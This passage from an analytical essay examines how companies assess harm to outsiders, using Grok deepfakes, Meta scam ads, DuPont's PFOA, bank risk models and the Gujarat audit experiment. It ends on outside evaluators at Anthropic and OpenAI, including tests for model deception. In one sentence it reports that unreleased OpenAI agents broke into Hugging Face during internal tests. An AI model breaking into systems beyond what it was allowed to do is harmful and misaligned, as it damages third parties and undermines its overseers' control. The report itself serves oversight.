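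X's existing safeguards were also poorly suited to images generated by Grok. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* lists them as automatic detection of rule-breaking content, labels for manipulated media, and fingerprint matching for known abuse images and for intimate images that people have reported. Fingerprint matching works well against copies of an old picture, but a picture that Grok has just made is not in any database. X's low rating for child sexual abuse material therefore relied on at least one control that could do little about newly generated images.

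An annual assessment would have been too slow in any case, because Grok published those 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Because harm can happen this quickly, the law requires an assessment before a company launches a feature with a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X carried out such an assessment for Grok and sent it to the Commission before launch, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X’s recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. The Commission lists gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being among the risks it is examining, so the case covers the people in the pictures as well as those who see them.

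EDRi, a European network of privacy and digital rights groups, says X integrated Grok without a meaningful risk assessment. The Commission has said only that the risks "seem to have materialised", and by early December, more than ten months into its investigation, it had not announced a decision. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the outcome should depend on whether X could have foreseen the risk and assessed it before launch, not on whether it could have prevented every harmful picture. X has a weak case on that test, because fake sexual images were a well-known use of this technology long before Grok could make them. X might still argue that Grok is a separate service, or produce an internal assessment that it never published.

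X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. That probably reduced the number of pictures and made it easier to identify the people who requested them. But it also made the feature a paid product, and the women in the pictures still had no say. X then announced that it had stopped all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. A Wired investigation nevertheless found that dozens of fake sexual images of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

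AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act does not currently cover Grok's website and mobile apps, so harmful features can remain available there while X removes them from its own platform. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms must include integrated services in their assessments. Even if the Commission agrees, a company could offer the riskiest features only on a separate site with fewer users.

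According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledges in its 2026 assessment that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But it treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere and then posted on X. A company that sees the problem this way will try to detect and remove pictures as they arrive, while one that admits its own tool makes them has to consider changing or withdrawing the tool, which could lose it subscribers. X now includes the harm it previously left out, but still plays down the part it could most easily prevent.

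X's view of the problem is partly right, because a lot of this material does come from elsewhere. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members linked to fake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight were shown in manipulated images that were still online. Others appeared in leftover search results or on pages that put their name and portrait next to a link to an undressing app. The researchers say that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, which the strictest EU duties don't reach. But their search can't establish how those sites compare with X, because it covered only sites already known for this kind of material.

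The researchers also criticise EU law for relying on victims to find and report the images. A woman who doesn't use X is unlikely to come across a fake picture of herself there unless somebody tells her. If X judges the size of the problem partly by the complaints it receives, it will miss many victims who have no account.

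## Where a firm's own estimates can be checked, how do they compare with the harm?

A company writing a risk assessment for a regulator knows who will read it, but it also makes estimates for its own use, such as how much a harmful product earns and what fines it might lead to. If a leak or lawsuit reveals these estimates, they can show whether the company misjudged a harm or understood and accepted it.

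### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The articles are reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which showed clear signs of fraud. In May 2025 its safety staff estimated that the platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

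Meta also estimated that this might cost it up to $1 billion in fines. According to a document from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Even if Meta paid $1 billion in fines every year, it would keep $6 billion of the $7 billion it earned annually from these advertisements. The same document says that Meta's leaders decided not to vet advertisers more thoroughly unless regulators were about to act.

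In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit was about 4 percent of what Meta earned in six months from the legally riskiest scam advertisements, and it included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. It charged less certain suspects higher prices to discourage them. If the systems correctly gave each of 100 advertisers a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, Meta would let all 100 continue at a higher price, although about 90 would be fraudsters. Banning them all would also hit about ten honest businesses, so some caution is reasonable. But leaving aside the effect of the higher prices, a 95 percent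 threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. That weighting is hard to justify if the victims' losses count in full.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He said that the 10.1 percent estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15 percent figure was not a hard limit, that Meta does not wait for regulators to force it to act, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

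Only a very large overcount would change the comparison with fines. If the revenue from the legally riskiest advertisements was half of Meta's estimate, it would still be more than three times the largest penalty Meta expected. The fall in user reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about fraudsters who had messaged users.

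According to the documents, Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem in 2022 because it regarded them as a bad user experience. This understated the harm, because people were losing their savings. Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands, since those scams might upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue. A celebrity with no Facebook account therefore got more attention than an ordinary user who lost money, even though the celebrity was an outsider. Meta seems to have ranked victims by how much trouble they could cause it, which fits the idea that a company gives a harm more weight when more of the harm falls back on the company.

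By late 2024 Meta had measured the problem, and it is better described as having discounted the harm when deciding how to respond. Executives presented its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon, although a pensioner who loses her savings to a fake investment is just as badly off where regulators are less likely to act. Meta did give the harm some weight, because it aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

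The clearest evidence of a firm discounting harm to outsiders comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can advertise to people abroad although Chinese citizens can't use the platforms. Meta calculated that 19 percent of its Chinese advertising revenue, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. When staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said it would not because "the revenue impact is too high".

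Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said that Meta had removed many dozens of the accounts. Meta had measured the harm and halved it, so it can't plausibly have been unaware of the harm or lacked a way to reduce it, though it may have had better uses for the team elsewhere.

Meta also has to assess such risks every year under the EU's Digital Services Act. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and likely the risk from scam advertisements was. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over its first four annual reports. The same document says Meta paid too little attention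 to particular tactics, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures appearing to recommend investments. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

If the Commission is right, Meta's formal assessments understated the risk and left out some of the ways it arises. In its announcement, the Commission doesn't compare those assessments with the documents that Reuters saw. If Meta gave the risk a mild rating in the same months that its staff were counting 15 billion scam advertisements a day, that rating would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

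Meta's projection implies revenue of about $160 billion in 2024. The maximum fine, 6 percent of revenue, would therefore be roughly $9.5 billion, more than a year's revenue from the legally riskiest scam advertisements. A fine that large would change Meta's calculation, but AliExpress was fined only €550 million, so Meta may have been realistic to expect a much smaller fine.

### PFOA in the drinking water

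Most of the scam victims were Meta's users, whereas the chemical company DuPont harmed people who lived near its West Virginia factory and drank the local water. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA there to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, and released some of the PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to work out what DuPont knew and what it stood to gain.

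By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down in the environment and built up in the human body. In 1981 it monitored the babies of seven workers exposed to the chemical while pregnant. Two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant and found PFOA in it.

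Executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste in an incinerator, and carrying on as before. They carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimated what the choices were worth in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from continuing to use PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Illness and early death among 70,000 neighbours | $369 million |
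| Penalties and settlements that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases, only people in the six closest water districts, and no environmental damage. For society as a whole, the incinerator would have been worth buying even if it had prevented only a tenth of that harm.

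For DuPont alone the answer was different. It eventually paid about $1.1 billion, but mostly in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that the paper uses, those payments were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Leaving reputation aside, the incinerator made financial sense for the company only if

probability of being caught × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a probability above about 19 percent. Put in terms of the returned share, DuPont would have bought the incinerator if it had expected just over 5 percent of its neighbours' losses to come back to it.

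Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so the executives did expect a large bill if somebody found out. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives must have put the chance of detection below 19 percent, since it took four unlikely events to hold DuPont to account. One was that the neighbours' lawyer normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. Another was that West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. If each of the four events had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

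This argument is weak because, even if the way DuPont was caught was unlikely, its chance of being caught somehow may have been high. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Some may have been trivial, since an amnesty encourages companies to report anything doubtful, but companies still seem to have been withholding a lot of information without being caught.

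It is also unfair to assume the executives knew the harm would reach $369 million, because that figure relies on a scientific panel's findings from 2012. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of exposure, though the memo left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents don't clearly show a conscious decision to hurt people.

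But DuPont also chose to remain uncertain. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued". We would expect this of a company with no financial reason to find out how much it harms others. When tests near the plant later showed more PFOA than DuPont's own guideline of 1 part per billion, the company replaced the guideline with one of 150 parts per billion. Some of the Canadian mine assessors also replaced a threshold with a less strict one.

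Comparing how DuPont treated its workers and its neighbours gives a rough test of whether it gave outsiders less weight. At the 1984 meeting, executives heard assurances that workers' exposure was below the company's limits. The memo contains no limit for the neighbours and no assurance that their water was safe. The test is rough because workers probably breathed in and touched much more PFOA than the neighbours drank, and a company doctor sees workers regularly. These differences help explain why DuPont would protect its workers first, but they are a weaker explanation for why it told the neighbours nothing.

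### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

The best-known internal calculation of this kind, Ford's for the Pinto, is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because its cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, showed that the improvements were not worth the cost. MacCoun's description of an $11 safety change that Ford rejected comes from the same story.

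Mother Jones also printed the memo's figures. Ford estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Making the change to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would cost $137 million.

Ford wrote the memo in 1973 to persuade the federal regulator that a proposed rule would cost more than it was worth. The number of vehicles in the table doesn't fit the story, because only a little over two million Pintos were on the road. The table's heading refers to the rollover test in a federal safety standard. According to Overlawyered, a legal blog that summarises a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the memo covered rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions or Pintos specifically. It also left out what Ford might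 have to pay in lawsuits.

The memo counts every death at the full assumed value, whether or not Ford would have had to pay anything, so it doesn't show a company weighing its legal bills against other people's lives. In terms of the earlier model, Ford argued as if λ were 1.

Critics can still object to the value Ford assumed for a life. The change would have been worth making if a death had counted for about $690,000 instead of $200,000. Shapira and Zingales value a life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars, or about $1.5 million in 1973 prices, which would have made the benefits about twice the costs. But Ford took the $200,000 figure from the regulator's own work, so the memo is poor evidence that the company valued lives less than the government did. A company fighting a rule also has an incentive to choose high estimates of the rule's cost, so the memo is doubtful evidence of how Ford designed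 its cars.

This doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. Ford recalled it in 1978, and the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, says six people died in fires after rear impacts before replacement parts were available. In March 1980 a jury acquitted Ford of a criminal charge over the deaths of three young women. The charge covered only whether Ford had failed to warn owners or offer a repair in time, and the jury did not hear the results of the government's crash tests.

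### Banks that estimate their own risk

Researchers can test self-assessment much more precisely in banking, where they have thousands of estimates and can see which borrowers later failed to repay. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. If a bank runs out of capital and fails, part of the cost falls on deposit insurers, taxpayers and the wider economy. Shareholders therefore have reason to prefer less capital than the public wants.

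International rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models to help decide how much capital a loan requires. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital required.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of the rules to compare banks' estimates. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, so for several years a large bank's capital depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans. A company might have borrowed from two such banks when only one had approval for that type of loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the same year, but only the bank with approval could reduce its required capital by making a low estimate.

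Banks with approval to use their own estimates to set their required capital put the same company's risk of default 22 to 29 percent lower than banks without approval did. If a bank without approval put the risk at 0.50 percent, for instance, a bank with approval would typically put it at 0.36 to 0.39 percent. For a loan of median risk, that difference reduces the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

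The lower estimates were also wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. In the 2021 version, they calculate that using actual defaults would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Estimates that had no effect on capital were not biased in this way.

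The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them, but their estimates of default did not reflect that risk. The interest rate protects the bank's own profits, while the estimate of default determines how much protection everyone else gets if the bank fails. This is probably the closest any study comes to comparing how carefully an organisation measures the same danger to itself and to others.

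However, the bias doesn't seem to have come from staff lowering old estimates, because an existing loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues conclude that the rules changed the banks' incentives, which made their models less accurate. A rating can therefore become biased without anyone deciding to falsify it, so a search for incriminating emails might find nothing.

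American data show a similar pattern. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of 15 very large banks that had shares in the same big loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69 percent above it.

Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates of default risk, gave lower estimates. For each percentage point by which a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was lower, its estimate of a borrower's probability of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital were as much as one percentage point lower than those from banks with plenty, a difference that could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. The effect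 was stronger for large loans and for borrowers whose shares were not publicly traded, where banks have more discretion because outsiders know less.

Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself as its capital rose and fell, so it probably doesn't arise just because banks with little capital are more relaxed about risk. Those banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that they left out information they had. The study compares banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults, so it can't show which banks were right. The German study does make the comparison with defaults.

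The two studies are good evidence that a stake in the answer lowers a rating, but weaker evidence about how organisations count harm to outsiders. A default hurts the bank first, and taxpayers lose money only if the bank's capital runs out. The banks also had an unusually direct incentive, because a rule meant that lower estimates saved them money. A Canadian department has a similar incentive when its score determines whether it needs an outside review. A company writing an AI risk assessment that nobody will act on does not, though it would also have less reason to do the work well.

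### AI risks in company filings

Researchers have no similar set of private AI risk estimates to check against outcomes. The nearest thing is the 10-K, the annual report in which US-listed companies describe the risks to their business. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share that named AI as a risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

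Most of the risks the companies name are risks to themselves. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38 percent mentioned, according to Fortune (2025). Forty-five companies worried that AI projects would disappoint, and 41 mentioned changing or uncertain regulation. Companies also mention bias and privacy, but often because of what they could do to the company. The Conference Board (2025), the business research group that did the count, warns that a biased decision can lead to "customer backlash, investor skepticism, and regulatory scrutiny", a list that omits the harm to a person wrongly refused a loan or a job.

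*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that 43 percent of the American companies it examines describe AI as a material risk. Legal and competitive risks dominate, and technology companies write a great deal about falling behind in the AI race. Many of them attribute harms to society to misuse by other people and rarely acknowledge their own part in developing the technology.

This does not prove that the companies neglect outsiders, because a 10-K, like SpaceX's prospectus, has to cover only what is material to the business or its investors. A company with $10 billion in revenue might have a hiring tool that will cost rejected applicants $60 million and the company $1 million. It could properly leave the tool out of its filing, and it may have assessed the harm to applicants thoroughly in another document.

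Stone referred Reuters to a passage in Meta's filings that tells investors its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". This is accurate and useful to shareholders, but a researcher who counted it as Meta's assessment of fraud would mistake the cost to Meta of stopping scams for the harm scams do to victims.

Companies' habit of blaming misuse by others is more informative, because securities law doesn't require it. A company could describe a harm to society as a business risk and still admit that its own design contributed. But lawyers have good reason to keep that admission out of a public filing, where a plaintiff could quote it, so even this evidence shows more about what companies are willing to put in writing than about what they believe.

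### Whose records come to light

The Meta and DuPont records became public because somebody suspected wrongdoing, so they can't show how common the problem is. The same is true of the regulators' cases against platforms. If a company gives up a profitable product to protect outsiders, no plaintiff will demand its files and journalists are less likely to be interested.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides some of the worst cases. A DuPont lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a written record about PFOA. The neighbours' lawyers got candid emails anyway, mostly because staff in the early days of email didn't realise the company's servers kept their personal messages. A company that learned from this would leave less evidence of equally bad behaviour.

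Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed unlikely to cause such a disaster. It was rich, well known and widely admired for its environmental record, so the usual theories predict that it would have been careful. Its case shows that wealth and a good reputation don't always make a company careful, but one case can't show how often they fail to.

Selection also happens within a company's files. Reuters saw some of the huge number of documents that Meta's staff wrote over the period. A safety team that wants a larger budget may overstate a problem, while a finance team may exaggerate the cost of fixing it. Stone's complaint about a selective view is therefore fair in principle. Meta could answer it by publishing the corrected revenue estimate and the rest of the plan that executives gave to Zuckerberg.

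The bank studies largely avoid these problems because supervisors collect estimates from banks whether or not the banks are under suspicion. Their findings are also more mixed than those from the scandals. In the American data, banks that rated loans as riskier than the median tended to outnumber those that rated them as safer, and the low estimates were concentrated among the banks that most needed to save capital.

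## Which outside checks make self-assessments more accurate?

If assessors give lower ratings when they have a stake in the answer, one remedy is to use assessors who have none. The best test of how to do this is a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

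Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out.

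The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a common pool, whatever the report said. The fee was high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
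- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limits, but the backchecks found that only 56 percent were. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. The old reports were least accurate for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit when 59 percent were.

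Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors reported about 18 percent of readings as just below the limit, roughly twice the share that the backchecks found there.

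The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, but something else could have changed at the same time. The changes probably also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no backchecks can take the money without reporting more accurately, and a plant that chooses its own auditor will still prefer a lenient one.

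### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at comparison plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty comparison plants inflate this difference, but a smaller one remains when the researchers cap those plants' readings.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit now had more honest reports but were still unlikely to be penalised, so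 they carried on much as before.

The tenant-screening company from the earlier example would respond in the same way. Suppose its assessor records only a quarter of the $60 million that a failure would cost rejected applicants, and an independent auditor corrects the figure. If the company bears 10 percent of the applicants' losses, the correction raises the value it places on the identity check from $0.52 million to $0.88 million. The check costs $2 million, so the company still declines it. If the company bears half of the losses, the same correction raises the value from $1 million to $2.8 million, and the company buys the check.

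Measuring harm to outsiders more accurately changes a company's decision only if the company bears enough of the consequences itself, or if someone else can use the measurement to force a different decision.

### Which failure each remedy can correct

| Remedy | Can it correct an omission? | Can it correct an understatement? | Can it correct discounting in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of affected groups | Yes, for groups on the list | No | No |
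| Consulting the people affected | Yes, if the organisation can find them | Partly | Only if they have real power |
| Publication | Partly | Partly | Only if bad publicity is costly |
| Threshold set by a public body | Only for the harms it covers | Yes, if someone independent measures them | Yes, if crossing it has consequences |
| Independent audit | Only if the auditor can widen the scope | Yes | No |
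| Regulator that can overrule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | It gives a reason to look | It gives a reason to measure | Yes, if the company can pay |
| Insurance | Partly | Yes, if the insurer can see the risk | Yes, through the premium |
| Legal protection for candid records | Partly | Partly | No, and it can make this worse |

A fixed list is the easiest way to prevent omissions. If the list for an image generator had included people who appear in pictures but don't use the service, X would have had to write something about them. A list can't ensure a good answer, though. On the Canadian form, the entry for ecosystems was "N/A". An assessor may also assume that anyone missing from the list doesn't count.

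People who bear a harm often know things about it that the company doesn't. Rejected tenants could tell the screening company how many weeks it takes to correct a false record and where they slept in the meantime, both of which affect how severe the harm is. But a company that chooses whom to consult can choose people who are easy to please, and nobody can consult future users. The Māori teams who assessed harm to cultural values in New Zealand had a say in the rating itself, while most people who comment on an assessment depend on the assessor to take their comments into account.

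Publishing a risk assessment lets outsiders notice missing harms and, years later, compare the ratings with what happened. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the text blander. A company could avoid some of this loss of detail by publishing a summary and giving the full version to somebody with the power to act on it.

When a public body sets a threshold, the assessor no longer decides how much harm is significant. Gujarat's pollution limits were such thresholds, and auditors under the old system evaded them by falsely reporting readings just below the limits. Someone independent therefore has to measure the harm, and a threshold changes decisions only if crossing it has a consequence, such as a delayed launch. Thresholds work much better for harms with an agreed unit, such as milligrams of a pollutant or the number of wrongly rejected applicants, than for harms without one,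 such as the public's loss of trust in photographs.

Independent auditors are best at correcting understatement of the harms they are asked to measure. The auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed set of pollutants, so even honest auditors would have missed any other pollutant.

A regulator that can block or change a product can correct all three failures, because it can replace the company's decision with its own. But it still gets most of its facts from the company, and it has its own incentives. The public will blame it for allowing a dangerous product but seldom for stopping a useful one, which can make it too cautious about visible harms. If it depends on the industry for information and future jobs, it may not be cautious enough.

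Liability increases the share of outsiders' losses that a company has to pay, which gives it a reason to investigate and prevent harms. The screening company would buy its identity check if it expected to pay 34 percent of applicants' losses instead of 10 percent. A rule that companies must tell applicants when software has rejected them would also help, since people can't sue over a decision they don't know about. Even with that rule, liability works poorly for harms that are hard to trace or larger than the company's assets.

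Compulsory insurance can help with harms that are larger than the company's assets. Suppose the law makes the screening company liable for all of the applicants' losses and requires it to insure against them. Without the identity check, the insurer expects to pay out 10 percent of $60 million, or $6 million. With the check, it expects to pay out 2 percent, or $1.2 million. If the premium reflects this difference, the company saves $4.8 million by spending $2 million on the check. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the check reduces the risk.

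A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for candid records, addresses companies' fear that a jury will see their frank estimates. A law might, for example, stop plaintiffs from using a company's risk assessment to seek punitive damages. Companies do respond to such offers. American chemical companies filed 11,000 late reports under the 1991 amnesty.

Too much legal protection would do more harm than good. If a safe harbour reduced the share of applicants' losses that the screening company expected to pay from 35 to 25 percent, the company might describe the harm more honestly but would stop paying for the identity check. A safer rule would protect only the estimate, preserve victims' right to compensation, and let regulators read the whole file. Neighbours learned what DuPont knew about their drinking water only because a court made the company hand over its documents.

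### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently tried a form of independent audit in which outsiders work in their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish all the information relevant to safety, because some is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

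*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR evaluators publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings.

METR found that a low rating in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a weak basis. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, because the models couldn't easily do the job of its most junior researchers. METR found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models already scored near the top of most relevant tests. The employees know the work well, but the sample was small and they all work for the company whose risk they were judging. In May, METR (2026) published an updated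 review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

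In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

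The public has to take much of METR's work on trust. METR says in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on something it had to leave out.

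OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

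The terms of outside checks vary between groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

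Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and running in OpenAI's own tests. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the companies the model might attack.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can report that it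 declined.

These agreements include at most one of the Gujarat reforms. Transluce refused payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still chose its assessors, and nobody makes surprise visits to repeat their work. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to do a larger assessment in early 2027, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it takes no fee.

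The OpenAI assessments concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. These are serious dangers to outsiders, but OpenAI already had them on its list. An assessor with this brief won't find out what data labellers earn or whose pictures a model can alter. The assessor may correct OpenAI's account if it understates a harm within the scope OpenAI set, but isn't likely to add harms that the scope leaves out.

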